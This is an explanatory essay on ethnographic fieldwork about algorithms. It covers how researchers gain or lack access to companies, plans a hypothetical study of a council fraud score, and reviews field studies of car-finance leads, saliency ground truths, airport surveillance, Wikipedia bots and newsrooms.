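In *Steps to an Ecology of Algorithms*, the sociologist Willem Schinkel (2023) doubts that the second term helps much. He opens with a technical definition but agrees with Seaver that it is of little use to social scientists. However, he thinks that giving a tangle of different things a new name does not make it easier to observe, and that calling it culture is no improvement. Anthropologists have never agreed on what culture is, and in his view they use the word mainly to mark out their field. He suggests that anthropology is a kind of algorithm that takes in anything and gives "culture" as its output. He adds that sociologists are just as predictable, because they find a "society of algorithms".

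The objection is strong. If culture means whatever people do, then algorithms are culture, but so are long division and door handles, and no discovery about Google or Whisper could disprove it. The claim that algorithms are culture does work as advice about where to look. Seaver admits that it is an old lesson about technology in general, and he warns anthropologists against presenting the assumptions they inherited as their conclusions, which is what Schinkel says Seaver has done.

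Schinkel proposes to study ecologies instead. The word comes partly from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who said that a computer is only one arc of a larger circuit that also includes a person and an environment. In an ecology many kinds of things affect one another, and the researcher doesn't assume that any of them comes first. Schinkel divides it into five aspects, which one could apply to Google Photos like this:

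| Aspect | What it covers | In Google Photos |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginaries | How people picture the technology | The amazement in 2015 that an app could label everything in a picture |
| Infrastructures | Cables, data centres, standards, code and labour | The training photographs and the servers that hold users' pictures |
| Interfaces | Screens, menus and links between programs | A search box that returns "no results" for gorillas |
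| Identities | The roles that a system gives to people | Users who report mistakes and so become unpaid testers |
| Investments and interests | Money and control | Google's view that the label is not worth the risk |

When ChatGPT appeared, universities were alarmed that students would use it to cheat. Schinkel points out that this alarm depended on how universities already worked, with constant testing and grading, much of it on computers because that is cheap. The same software would not have caused this problem in a university that taught differently. Someone who studied only the engineers would have missed the universities' role.

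Even so, Schinkel's alternative, the ecology, is open to his own objection. He describes an ecology, in borrowed phrases, as a "domain of entanglement" or an emergent web of relationships, which is no more precise than "something people do". He accepts that what belongs to it depends on the observer. A researcher who looks for five kinds of entanglement will find them as reliably as an anthropologist finds culture. Schinkel even says he chose the heading "identities" mainly so that it would begin with the same letter as the others. An ecology also has no obvious boundary, since a researcher who traces a cable to its owner could go on to trace the owner's investors.

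The five headings do give a researcher more places to look, which matters in the case of Google Photos. In 2023, Apple's photo app, like Google's, could not find most primates. The habits of one office at Google can't explain the gap in Apple's app, but a common interest in avoiding a scandal could, as Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist at Rice University, suggested to The New York Times. Seaver could reply, perhaps rightly, that a fear shared by a whole industry is part of its culture. But a researcher who had looked only for the culture of the Photos team would have had no reason to test Apple's app.

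## How is the fieldwork done, and what if the company refuses access?

Ethnographers usually start with a rough question and change it as they learn more. Someone researching the gorilla label, for example, might begin by studying Google's engineers and end up studying the employees who tested the app.

The later steps are easiest to follow in a real study, and *Organizational Ignorance* (2016), by the sociologist Ann-Christina Lange, is useful because access was so poor. Lange studied high-frequency trading firms, which use fast algorithms to trade with their own money. Some of them profit from prices in New York and Chicago that nearly always move together. Data normally took 13 milliseconds to travel between the exchanges, but firms with microwave links cut this to about 8 and traded before the slower data arrived. Rivals can copy such strategies, so the firms are very secretive, and Lange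 wanted to know how this secrecy affected their work.

### From a question to a finished account

Traders copy one another across firms as well as within them, so Lange needed more than one site. She observed five firms, some for a few hours and one for six weeks, and did 82 interviews with traders and others in the industry, including lawyers, compliance officers and technology suppliers.

A researcher has to persuade somebody with authority to let her in, and that person then influences what she sees. Lange's hosts controlled her access to the trading room, meetings, training sessions and job interviews, and traders rarely agreed to show her their desks. She was the only woman in any of the firms and knew the least about programming and finance. She therefore treats her material as partly what the traders wanted her to see. More generally, Christin says that two ethnographers with the same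 question will collect different data because people respond to them differently. A trader might hide a strategy from a former colleague and explain it to a sociologist who couldn't use it, or the other way round.

Researchers watch people as well as interviewing them, because people leave things out when they describe their work, as Forsythe's engineers did. *Why would you buy an electric car on Jetski Friday?*, a study of an options trading room, describes watching seven traders for nine to ten hours a day. These long days are often dull, but they can reveal rare events that a trader may never think to mention, such as overriding a program once a week.

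Kitchin suggests asking designers in interviews how they set their objectives and turned them into code, what constrained them, what they argued about with colleagues or clients, and when the project changed direction. Questions about arguments are especially useful because the answers usually include the rejected option.

Lange wrote her observations in research diaries. Good notes separate what the researcher saw, what somebody told her and what she concluded. For example, she might write that a trader switched off a program at 10:42, that he said the market felt wrong, and that he seems not to trust the program around government announcements. If she later learns there was no announcement that day, she has to change only her conclusion.

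She then compares the accounts. Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert (2016), in *Cultures of High-frequency Trading*, point out that people's opinions of high-frequency trading depend on their position in the market. Firms that trade for their own profit tend to think it is good for markets, while institutional investors, such as pension funds, have mixed or negative views. A researcher who interviewed only the trading firms would mistake their view for a consensus. Lange looks for regularities in how traders explain their work, rather than treating what they told her as a reliable record of events. This is a sound way to learn how traders think, but she would need a document or another witness to find out which of two conflicting accounts is true.

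Christin advises researchers to seek out people who differ as much as possible on the point in question, and to stop when the same situations and remarks keep coming up. Such repetition can mislead a researcher who met all her informants through one manager, because it may reflect the manager's choice of people. That researcher should at least look for somebody who left the company on bad terms.

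Ethnographers usually change names. Seaver calls his music company Whisper, and readers can't tell which company it was. But he also writes that an employee he calls Brad sat by the windows with the other five members of the radio team, so Brad's colleagues could probably recognise him under any name. To protect an informant from his boss, a researcher may also need to leave out the informant's job and the date, which makes the account harder to check. Christin passes on a useful exercise from Mitchell Duneier, which is to imagine how the people who refused to talk would react if they read the finished text.

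### Joining the team

A researcher who gains access can watch the programmers or work with them. Scott Rosenberg watched programmers at a software company that, according to Kitchin, gave him full access, including to senior managers and phone conferences. Yuri Takhteyev joined an open-source project in Rio de Janeiro, where he wrote code and socialized with the other members.

An observer with Rosenberg's access can compare what managers promise with what programmers are doing the next day, but he depends on others to tell him which changes to the code matter. A programmer like Takhteyev can judge that for himself, and he learns how it feels when a colleague rejects his work. But he has less time to watch others, and if the team adopts his suggestion, he is studying a project he has partly shaped.

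Companies often ask visitors to sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract not to reveal certain information. Kitchin notes that many companies are reluctant to show their algorithms even to people who have signed one. How much a researcher can publish depends on what the contract covers. If it covers only code and settings, she could still report that Brad tuned his stations by ear, but not the weight he chose. If it covers everything people say in the building, she may learn a lot and be able to publish almost none of it.

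Some companies also want to review drafts, which can distort a body of research even if every published sentence is true. Suppose ten companies each admit a researcher on condition that they can block publication. Five of the studies find a serious fault, and the companies block four of those. Only one of the six published studies reports a fault, so a reader would conclude that about 17% of companies have a serious fault when the true figure is 50%. Researchers may also soften their drafts in advance to avoid a fight.

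A researcher can reduce the damage by agreeing on terms with the company before she starts. The company could have a month to correct factual errors and remove trade secrets, but no right to change her conclusions. She should then tell readers what the company was entitled to remove and whether it removed anything.

### Working from outside

Seaver developed his tactics for researchers who have no access to a company, or only occasional access. People who study secretive groups have often had to solve this problem. Seaver borrowed much of his approach from Hugh Gusterson, who studied nuclear weapons scientists, and he told Social Science Space that two of his favourite recent ethnographies were about Freemasons and stage magicians.

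One tactic is to collect scraps from many places, which Seaver calls scavenging. A post on the blog inkdroid (2018) quotes his account of comparing engineers' off-the-record industry gossip with press releases and the engineers' own social media posts. He also used mailing lists, patent applications and hackathons, where programmers build something together in a day or two. An engineer's hint that his company has dropped a feature is weak evidence, but it becomes much stronger if the company's job advertisements have also stopped mentioning the feature. The researcher must check that her sources are independent, because three people at a conference may all be repeating the same rumour.

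Seaver also treats interviews as fieldwork, observing how people talk as well as what they tell him. He liked to ask engineers to explain basic techniques he already understood, because people use comparisons when they teach. Some compared their work to gardening or plumbing, others to architecture or policing. An engineer who thinks of himself as a gardener might leave an odd result for a while to see what comes of it, while one who thinks of policing might remove it at once, but the researcher has to see what they do with an odd result to find out. Repeat interviews can also help, since some of Seaver's interviewees gave the company line at first and "spilled the beans" after several meetings.

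A third tactic is to listen for different voices within a company. Carrigan (2019), in *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique*, quotes Seaver's warning against statements such as "Facebook has claimed", since an engineering team has little connection to a founder or to the intern who runs the social media account. With Google Photos, for example, the company defended its block on gorillas, while former employees described what had gone wrong. A researcher who attributed both accounts to "Google" would hide the difference. Seaver adds that critics sometimes miss a joke. An engineer who says "the algorithm knows best" when it has just recommended a Christmas carol in July is probably being sarcastic.

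Finally, Seaver recommends keeping notes on how people grant or withhold access, which he calls the texture of access. A non-disclosure agreement is then something to study as well as an obstacle. The traders who kept Lange away from their desks showed her what they thought a visitor might give away. A single refusal is hard to interpret, because a company may fear thieves, lawsuits or bad publicity, or may just be busy, but a pattern of decisions about access is more informative. For example, a company that shows its code to a visiting computer scientist but won't let a sociologist talk to the complaints department is probably not worried about trade secrets.

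Seaver recommends scavenging to people who are interested in the lasting culture around algorithms rather than in how one algorithm was set up at one moment. A researcher could use it to learn what engineers at music companies generally mean by a good recommendation, but a musician who wants to know why her song disappeared from a playlist last Tuesday will need other evidence.

### Christin's three strategies

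Christin agrees with Seaver about scraps and voices, and adds three strategies that don't require anyone to see the code.

Christin calls the first method refraction, after the way light bends as it passes from air into water. The researcher chooses a workplace that is adopting an algorithm and finds out how people did the job before. She then records what changes, such as who becomes responsible for the new numbers, who ignores them and who uses them to win arguments. Afterwards she repeats the study in another workplace. Christin did this in American and French newsrooms with software that shows how many people are reading each article, and found that staff in different newsrooms used it in very different ways. If two newsrooms have the same software, the software alone can't explain why they use it differently.

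A researcher using the comparison method studies different tools in different fields, lists what the cases have in common, and then looks for what is peculiar to each tool. Christin and Sarah Brayne compared the predictive software that police departments use with the risk scores that criminal courts use. But police departments are also far more hierarchical than courts, so with only two cases, a researcher can't easily tell whether a difference in behaviour comes from the tool or from the chain of command. Adding a police department that used a court-style risk score would help.

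Christin uses "triangulation" to mean letting algorithms help with the fieldwork, a narrower sense than the usual one of checking one kind of evidence against another. She and Rebecca Lewis studied YouTubers who make videos about quarrels between YouTube celebrities. They followed these creators online and contacted every relevant person whom YouTube, Twitter and Instagram then recommended to them. The researchers also learned through these platforms how the creators saw them. Creators compared notes about the interviews in private chats and sometimes sent those messages to the researchers by mistake. At the end of one interview, a creator revealed that they had been recording it and asked to post it. The researchers later understood this as an attempt to distract attention from a racism scandal.

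This is a quick way to find people, but the platforms choose whom to suggest, and they may never suggest a creator with few followers. Christin and Lewis also read a forum where fans discussed these quarrels, which gave them a partial check. The people being studied can also contact the researchers. Creators kept sending Christin and Lewis material after the interviews ended, and Christin warns that researchers who study hostile groups online can face harassment and death threats.

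### An algorithm for a walk

If every company refuses access, a researcher can still write her own algorithm and record how she does it. Malte Ziewitz did this when he and a companion walked through Oxford, using simple rules to decide which way to go at each junction.

Suppose the walkers follow a rule, simpler than a real one would be, to turn left at one junction and right at the next. They soon come to an alley and have to decide whether it counts as a junction. Then they reach a dead end, so they have to add a rule about turning back and decide whether doing so uses up a left or a right. Someone who read only the final rules would not learn that the walkers had to make a decision about the alley.

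Ziewitz's article won a prize from a section of the American Sociological Association. ASA EMCA's *2020 EMCA Best Paper Award* (2020) notes that the walkers changed the algorithm to keep it workable and that seemingly neutral rules led to ethical dilemmas. It adds that the rules removed both the need and the opportunity for the two men to discuss what each of them wanted. A manager who lets a score settle a disagreement between colleagues may avoid a similar discussion.

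Kitchin thinks the method is useful but sees several weaknesses. It is hard to be critical of your own decisions, and knowing you will have to write about them may change them. You also can't report habits you don't notice. And a walk through Oxford has little effect on anyone else, whereas most people want to understand algorithms that affect lives. Kitchin suggests contributing to open-source software that others use, or openly taking part in a commercial project as a programmer. The walk is probably most valuable as practice for studying programmers, because someone who has argued about an alley knows to ask them about similar decisions in their own work.

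### Informants who don't understand the system

All of this depends on finding somebody who can explain the system. In high-frequency trading there is often no such person, partly because firms want it that way. Lange quotes Ken Griffin, head of the trading firm Citadel, on "how many important ideas can be expressed in two sentences". An employee who knows a strategy can easily take it to a rival, so firms try to let their staff know as little as possible about it. Lange found that the firms hid knowledge from their own staff much as they hid it from outsiders.

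Speed makes this worse. *Cultures of High-frequency Trading* observes that traders may be responsible for what an algorithm does on their behalf in a place they can't enter. During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by more than 600 points. The authorities later accused the British trader Navinder Sarao of contributing to the crash with fake orders, but other researchers found no evidence that he had caused it. An ethnographer who interviewed every trader at work that afternoon could learn what they saw and when they switched off their programs, but she could not expect any of them to know the cause.

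Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert (2018), in *On studying algorithms ethnographically*, call trading algorithms "objects of ignorance" for traders and ethnographers alike. They propose studying that ignorance instead of waiting for an informant to explain the algorithm. They place ways of understanding an algorithm on a scale from quasi-object to quasi-subject, terms they take from the philosopher Michel Serres. Roughly, an algorithm can be more like a tool that a trader uses or more like another participant whose moves he has to respond to. The researcher can therefore study how a trader works with a program he can't explain, by watching what he checks before he starts it, how big a loss he accepts before he stops it, and whom he calls when it does something strange.

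The ethnographer also needs to find out why each person doesn't know. If the firm forbids them to know, somebody else probably does, and she can ask who benefits from the arrangement. If nobody ever told them, the gap may be an accident of training. If nobody could know, more interviews won't help, and she may need trading records or an experiment. These reasons are hard to tell apart in one conversation, because people also say "I don't know" as a polite way to keep a secret they promised to keep. Someone who has left the firm may answer differently.

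### A plan for studying a fraud score

Suppose a city council buys software that gives every claim for housing benefit a fraud score from 0 to 100, and staff investigate every claim that scores 70 or more. The council's eight investigators can each handle 25 cases a month, and the software sends them about 200 a month in total. After some weeks in the office, a researcher suspects that managers chose 70 to keep the eight investigators busy, not because fraud becomes likely at that score.

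It would be easy to collect remarks that support this. Before going further, she should write down what would count against it.

| Question | Where to look | What would count against her reading |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the council buy the software? | The tender, committee minutes and the official who signed the contract | The council set a target for fraud detected and never discussed workload |
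| Who chose 70? | Old settings, emails and the supplier's engineers | The supplier tested several cut-offs and recommended 70 before it knew how many investigators there were |
| Does the cut-off follow staffing? | Monthly staff lists, compared with the dates of any changes | Two investigators leave, the cut-off stays at 70 and unopened cases pile up |
| Does the score decide who gets investigated? | Whole days beside the investigators, then the files on the same cases | They often drop claims above 70 and open claims below it |
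| Do other councils do the same? | A trade fair and a second council with the same software | A council with far more investigators for its caseload also uses 70 |

The staffing question is the clearest test of her reading. If two investigators leave, the other six can handle only 150 cases a month. If her reading is right, managers will then raise the cut-off until the software sends about 150. If they leave it at 70, the backlog will grow by 50 cases a month. A rise would not quite prove her right, because the supplier might have updated the software in the same week, so she needs the emails as well as the dates.

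She should ask the supplier early whether programmers wrote the scoring rules or the system learned them from past cases. *Algorithmic Regimes*, by Jarke, Prietl and colleagues, advises researchers to choose methods that suit the answer. If the system learned its rules, she will also have to interview the people who chose the past cases.

If the council refuses to let her in, she could look for published tenders and minutes, request the old settings under a freedom of information law, and interview former investigators. She could also ask welfare advisers, who see the letters that claimants receive and may notice when investigations become more or less common. She wouldn't be able to watch the investigators work, so her answer about how they use the score would rest on what people told her, and she should say so. She shouldn't count the refusal as evidence for her reading, because a fraud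 department has a legitimate reason to hide its cut-off from people who might try to stay just below it.

Claimants need the most protection, since they could lose their income if her notes reached the council. She should keep their names out of the notes. Because there are only eight investigators, she may also have to avoid describing any of them closely.

All eight investigators may tell her that management picked 70 to match their workload. If dated test results show that the supplier recommended 70 before anyone had discussed staffing, she should give up her explanation of how the council chose the number and ask why eight people who use the score every day believe otherwise.

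## What have field studies of algorithms found?

The council's fraud score is invented, but researchers have done fieldwork of this kind in a car-finance business, an image laboratory, an airport, newsrooms, a police department and a court. Most of the best-known studies appeared before 2021, so they describe the tools and habits of the 2010s. Some researchers followed people building a system, and others followed people who had to work with one.

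### From a good lead to a score of 500

Passi and Barocas (2019) had unusually good access for *Problem Formulation and Fairness* because one of them worked for six months as a data scientist at the company they studied, a large American e-commerce and media business they call DataVector. The data science team had eight to eleven members, including the researcher, who wrote more than 400 pages of notes and conducted more than 50 interviews with data scientists, managers and analysts.

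Their case is a project for a subsidiary they call CarCorp. CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to buy a car on finance, and sold these records, known as leads, to car dealers. Its project manager wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

Nobody at CarCorp had a settled idea of what a good lead was. Some staff thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. Over the course of the project the definition changed like this:

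1. A good lead brings the dealer business.
2. A good lead is a person who can get finance.
3. A good lead for a particular dealer is a person whom that dealer would finance.
4. A good lead is a person with a credit score above 500.

The third definition made sense because dealers had different rules for approving people. The software would match each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. But a model can learn this only from records of past approvals, and few dealers shared theirs. The data scientists advised CarCorp to start collecting these records, and meanwhile the two teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

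They chose credit scores, which matter a lot to dealers. American law prevented CarCorp from getting anyone's exact score without consent, but the company had a rough range for about a tenth of its leads, and the teams hoped to predict the rest. The ranges came from several suppliers who divided the scale differently, so one might put a person in 476–525 and another in 451–500. A data scientist called Alex was trying to reconcile them when the business analysts suggested a simpler approach. Market research and industry talk suggested that approval was much more likely above 500, so Alex would only have to predict whether a person's score was above or below 500.

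The shortcut still left Alex with the range 476–525, which contains people on both sides of the line. A great many records fell in that range, and his best models separated them only slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data by postcode did not help. The credit agency Experian sold richer data, but Alex couldn't tell whether it would help until the company had paid for it. The company didn't buy it and halted the project two months later.

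If someone with a score of 480 lived near a dealer that had often financed people like her, CarCorp would have sent her details to that dealer under the third definition and to nobody under the fourth. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that the third was fairer, because it would have copied the dealers' past decisions, including any prejudice in them, whereas the fourth might have introduced dealers to people they had previously ignored. The staff never explicitly discussed the ethics of either definition. They changed the definition because of the data they had, the price of getting more and the difficulty of the prediction.

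If the project had succeeded, CarCorp could have met the first demands of Loi and his colleagues by publishing its goal (better leads), its measure (a score above 500) and its accuracy. Readers would still not have learned that the teams had wanted to use the dealers' own decisions but lacked the records. Because the project failed, there was no product to document, and an outsider would probably never have heard of it without the fieldwork.

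Even the participants had begun to lose sight of the earlier definitions. Ron, a business analyst, explained the failure by saying that people have bad credit for thousands of reasons, so it is hard to tell one kind from another. That explains well why the fourth definition failed, but it has little to do with whether CarCorp could have sent dealers better leads.

The evidence for Alex's difficulties is strong because the researcher took notes on those conversations as they happened, in June 2017. The quotations about how the business staff had narrowed the goal come from interviews that November, after the company had halted the project, so hindsight may have made the sequence seem neater than it was. Passi and Barocas report seeing similar dynamics in several other projects at DataVector but describe only this one in detail.

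### Who decides the right answers?

*We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017) describes how a research laboratory made its own examples of the right answer, which CarCorp had lacked. From November 2013 to December 2015, Jaton studied a laboratory at a European technical institute where researchers developed software for processing photographs. The director supported the study, and Jaton took part in seminars, meetings and social events. He also recorded the weekly meetings of three young researchers who were writing a program for what computer scientists call saliency detection, which means finding the parts of a picture that first attract people's attention.

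For years researchers could not properly test programs that pick out what catches the eye in ordinary photographs, because people disagree about what that is. In 2007 a team led by Tie Liu got around this by limiting the problem to pictures with a single salient object. From 130,099 pictures, they kept the 20,840 that they thought had one. Three people then drew a rectangle around the object in each picture, and the team dropped every picture where the rectangles had less than 80% of their area in common, which left about 13,000.

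Computer scientists call a collection of inputs and their correct outputs a ground truth. Liu's team put theirs online, and other laboratories competed to match it. Those laboratories' programs became good at finding one obvious object, often in the middle of the picture, because Liu's team had removed the pictures that didn't fit that description.

The three researchers wanted a program that could handle cluttered pictures, include faces, and rank several things by importance. To build and test it, they needed a new set of right answers. They gathered 800 pictures, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, 632 of which showed faces. They worried about a basketball photograph because people who recognised the players might mark them for being famous. The laboratory paid about $950 for thirty online workers to draw rectangles around whatever attracted their attention. Precise outlines would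 have been too slow and expensive to buy, so the researchers spent a week tracing them by hand. They designed the program only after this work was done, using 250 of the pictures, and tested it on the rest.

The researchers' program beat all the existing programs they compared it with, but a major conference rejected their paper in June 2014. The reviewers wanted results on the older ground truths as well. One of the three researchers told Jaton that the test would have made no sense, because the older collections had hardly any faces and "always have a bird or something" in the centre. Jaton says they hadn't run it mainly because they would have lost.

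For example, a photograph might have a dog in the middle and two faces near the edge. Program A marks only the dog, while program B marks the dog and both faces. Precision is the share of a program's marks that are right answers, and recall is the share of the right answers that it marks.

| | Right answer is the dog | Right answers are the dog and both faces |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | Precision 100%, recall 100% | Precision 100%, recall 33% |
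| Program B | Precision 33%, recall 100% | Precision 100%, recall 100% |

Each program wins on the answers its makers had in mind, and neither program has to change for the ranking to reverse.

A year later the researchers submitted the same program and pictures to a smaller conference. This time they presented the pictures as their main contribution and the program as an example of what one could do with them, and they won the prize for best short paper.

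Jaton concludes that "we get the algorithms of our ground truths". He also argues that nobody can rank two programs built on different ground truths, only call them different. I think this is too strong, because a camera company could test both programs on its customers' holiday photographs and find out which was better for that purpose. The reviewers also had a point, because results on the older collections would have shown readers what the new program's designers gave up to find faces. But Jaton is right that a high score shows only that a program matches somebody's answers, and that a critic should ask who chose those answers and how.

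Jaton's recordings are good evidence because they preserve what the researchers said while they were still deciding, though they cover only one project. His later book, *The Constitution of Algorithms*, draws on what it describes as a four-year laboratory study, but it doesn't add a second laboratory. *Groundwork for AI* (Jaton, 2023) examines a different field, cancer treatment. A consortium called TESLA set up a benchmark for software that predicts neoantigens, the altered protein fragments by which the immune system can recognise a tumour. There too, the reference data determined what the software could look for and how anyone could score it.

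More recent fieldwork has found human judgment in the same places. *Invisibility of Computer Vision*, a 2025 conference paper, reports on nine months in a computer-vision laboratory. To sort data, look for faults and check results, the scientists relied on their eyes and on skills they could not fully put into words.

People outside the development team can also influence the answers. In *What is Worth Seeing*, Yrivarren and Domènech studied the arrival of an AI imaging system in a hospital-type laboratory that analyses microbes. Its developers and the laboratory's staff had to negotiate the system's rules for classifying images. The people who drew rectangles for Jaton's researchers had no such influence, since they saw only a short instruction and a button for the next picture.

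### Six bags or 2,654

In *The Everyday Life of an Algorithm*, Neyland (2019) describes a three-year project, funded with €2.8 million from the European Union, to build a new kind of video surveillance for an airport and a train station. Such a system has to process whatever passes the camera, whereas the researchers Jaton studied could leave out awkward photographs. The consultancy that ran the project invited Neyland to oversee its ethics, and he arranged to study it as an ethnographer at the same time. He sat in on the technical meetings, set up an ethics board and demonstrated the system to outsiders. This role let him see much that a visitor would not, but it also made him partly responsible for the project.

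The software was supposed to pick out the few pieces of footage that security staff needed to see and delete the rest, perhaps 95% of it, so that staff would watch and store less film of ordinary travellers. The rule for abandoned luggage was simple. The system should raise an alert if

- it found an object in the area that it classed as luggage,
- the object was separate from any person,
- the distance between them was greater than a set limit, and
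- this had lasted longer than a set time.

In the early meetings, most participants thought that such rules were more or less finished and that the engineers could simply add them to the new system. But before the software could apply a rule, it had to identify which parts of the video were people and which were bags. It subtracted a stored image of the empty building and compared the remaining shapes with models of people and luggage.

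In the first live test, the team ran the system on the airport's cameras for six hours before the security staff arrived to see the results. It flagged 2,654 items, or one every eight seconds. The staff estimated that they would normally flag about six suspicious items in that time. When the computer scientists later checked a sample, they found that the system had flagged sections of wall, reflections, a couple embracing and a person studying the departure board.

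Nobody could work out the system's accuracy that day because there were too many alerts to check. The computer scientists assumed that about 2,648 were wrong, which would mean that 99.8% were false alarms. That figure is correct only if the other six were genuine, and six was only the staff's estimate for a typical day. But these doubts hardly matter, since no security team could respond to an alert every eight seconds.

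Neyland, who was in charge of ethics on the project, had already shown the system to academics, data protection officials, politicians and civil liberties groups and asked them to criticise it. He used recordings in which project members acted out suspicious behaviour, and told his audiences so. He had spent a long time inside the project and believed the recordings gave a more or less realistic picture of what the system could do. After the live test, the computer scientists explained that the system worked best with high cameras, steady light and 15 frames a second, and poorly with crowds, sunshine and shiny floors. The recordings had avoided these problems, so he had unknowingly made the system look better than it was.

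The next demonstration was for the European funders. At a planning meeting, one of the computer scientists said that the system didn't work well enough and suggested using recorded film. When nobody replied, he asked the coordinator, "do you want to tell the truth?", and again nobody replied. The coordinator then decided on a live test at the airport and a recording of an "idealised version" for the train station, and proposed telling the reviewers that there had not been enough time to move the equipment. In the end, the team could demonstrate abandoned-luggage detection only by controlling the floor, the lighting, the type of bag and the owner's behaviour.

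The software also failed to delete all the footage. It left stray frames of video behind, and the log that was supposed to prove the footage was gone kept recording that some of it remained. The coordinators then wrote a report for possible investors that included growth forecasts for the surveillance market and described 44 competitors as inferior, but left out how well the system worked. Neyland's account ends with the system as an investment proposal, rather than in use by airport staff.

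Nothing was wrong with the algorithm in Dourish's narrow sense of the word, since the four conditions describe an abandoned bag well enough. The system failed because it couldn't distinguish bags from other objects, and someone who read only the rule would have had no reason to expect 2,654 alerts.

The case is evidence of how people behave when a project cannot deliver all that was promised, but it is only weak evidence of how well today's software can recognise a suitcase. The account of the meeting depends on Neyland's notes, and a coordinator might have remembered the meeting differently, but the alert count does not depend on anyone's interpretation.

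### Code that anyone can read

Companies' usual reasons for secrecy hardly apply to Wikipedia. Volunteers write the encyclopedia, anyone can edit it, and the site keeps a public record of almost every change. It also depends heavily on bots, programs that make edits without a person approving each one. Around 2010, bots made about half the edits on the page where Wikipedians report vandals, and people using semi-automated tools made another 30%.

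*Open Algorithmic Systems* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2016) draws lessons about opening the black box from several years of ethnographic research on Wikipedia's bots. *Beyond opening up the black box* (Geiger, 2017) concentrates on what people have to learn before they can take part in such an automated site. Geiger was a veteran Wikipedia editor as well as a researcher, and could therefore write from personal experience about how the bots and the site's informal rules fit together.

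Suppose a newcomer writes an article about her town's brass band and it disappears within an hour. The public log gives the name of the account that removed it and the abbreviation of a rule. A veteran would know from this whether a person or a bot removed the article, where to object, and what kind of newspaper article would be enough to save the page. The newcomer has the same information but may not realise that she can object.

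Geiger also points out that veterans and administrators chose what to automate over 15 years. They built the bots around their own routines, so the bots save time mainly for people who already know those routines. Publishing more code would not help newcomers much. Geiger therefore argues that researchers who want to open black boxes should also study how an organisation teaches new members.

This is good evidence that people can be shut out of a system with few secrets. But the method describes what veterans know better than it describes what confuses newcomers, because veterans have to remember or imagine being new. Following a dozen newcomers through their first month would be a more direct test. The obstacle may also be smaller now than in 2017, since a newcomer can ask a chatbot what the abbreviation means, although she would still have to persuade the veterans.

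### The same figures in New York and Paris

Newsroom staff may also be able to see what a program shows them and still disagree about what to do with it. Christin compared American and French newsrooms in the first half of the 2010s by observing and interviewing journalists, focusing mostly on one site in New York and one in Paris. Both sites counted their readers with similar software and needed more readers to earn money from advertising.

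In New York, editors watched the figures closely and used them to choose headlines and decide which articles to promote, while many writers paid them less attention and cared more about what other journalists thought of their work. This division was less clear in Paris, where writers often scorned chasing clicks but followed their own figures anxiously, partly because they saw a large readership as a sign that an article had mattered in public life.

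Christin attributes the difference to the history of journalism in each country. American news organisations have long tried to keep editorial and commercial work apart, while French journalists have traditionally seen themselves as participants in political and intellectual debate. Her explanation is plausible, and her interviews at other news organisations give it some support. But two newsrooms also differ in their managers, finances and the age of their staff. Her explanation would be weaker if writers at a second New York site worried about clicks as much as the Parisians did.

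The second site was worth studying because a researcher who had visited only the Paris newsroom might easily have concluded that the software makes writers anxious.

Sarah Brayne and Christin reached almost the opposite result in 2020, when they combined Brayne's fieldwork in a large urban police department with Christin's in a medium-sized criminal court. Supporters recommended both the police's predictive software and the court's risk scores as more objective and efficient than human discretion, but many of the intended users in both places resisted them in similar ways. They feared losing their skills to the software and giving managers a new way to watch them.

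Some police officers and legal professionals resisted by ignoring predictions or giving them little weight. Others interfered with the data. Police officers could obstruct the devices that tracked their cars, and court staff could adjust a score's inputs until it gave the result they thought was right. The methods differed because patrol officers work under close command and so worried about data on their own movements, while legal professionals have more freedom to disregard a number.

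Brayne and Christin conclude that the tools move discretion to places where it is harder to see, rather than removing it. This limits what an audit can show. ProPublica's figures for COMPAS showed how the scores differed between black and white defendants, but a biased score does no harm if the judge ignores it, and even a fair one could do harm if a clerk had adjusted the answers for some defendants and not for others. Somebody has to spend time in the court to find out whether either happens.

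Brayne and Christin's fieldwork covers one police department and one court, and people who resist a tool may be more eager to talk about it than people who follow it. The fieldwork can therefore establish that people resist these tools and how they do it, but not how often.

### Which findings recur?

The studies differ in what the researchers could see, so a finding is more convincing if it turns up in several of them.

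| Finding | Where it appears | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals change to fit what people can measure | CarCorp, the saliency laboratories, the cancer benchmark | All of them lacked agreed right answers at the start |
| People's unwritten skills keep a system working | The image laboratories, Wikipedia | Ethnographers expect to find such skills |
| A tool's effects depend on the organisation | The newsrooms, and partly the police and the court | Each comparison has only two main sites |
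| Developers show a system in conditions that suit it | The airport | A single project in serious trouble |
| Open records are of little use to newcomers | Wikipedia | A single community, which a veteran described |

The first finding has the best support. One researcher worked for a business and the other was a guest in a university laboratory, and both watched people redefine a vague word, "quality" or "saliency", until a computer could score it. Obermeyer's team found a third example, the hospital tool that predicted cost instead of illness, from data without any fieldwork.

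The two cases differ, though, because CarCorp changed its goal to fit the data it had, while Jaton's researchers kept their goal and made new data for it. This was largely because the researchers could get suitable data more easily. They needed $950, some pictures from the internet and a few months of their own time. CarCorp would have had to persuade car dealers all over the country to report their decisions, which the dealers had little reason to do. So an outsider who finds a strange measure in a system should ask what it would have taken to get a better one.

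Interviews with practitioners gave similar results. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine people who build, manage or regulate AI systems. They complained that their organisations valued speed and efficiency above ethical reflection. This is weaker evidence than fieldwork because nobody watched them at work. People who agree to an interview about bias will naturally talk about it, but at CarCorp bias did not explicitly come up while staff were choosing what to predict.

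Field studies have reported the finding about unwritten skills in every decade since Forsythe's work on expert systems, and Brad's ear for a radio station is another example. Christin cites studies of technology companies in which engineers exaggerated what their software could do and hid how much of its work people were doing. The repeated finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because ethnographers go to a workplace expecting to find unwritten skills. The airport is a better test because the software there had to work without them. Guards can recognize a wall or see that two people are hugging, but nobody had thought of this as expertise until the system flagged 2,654 items.

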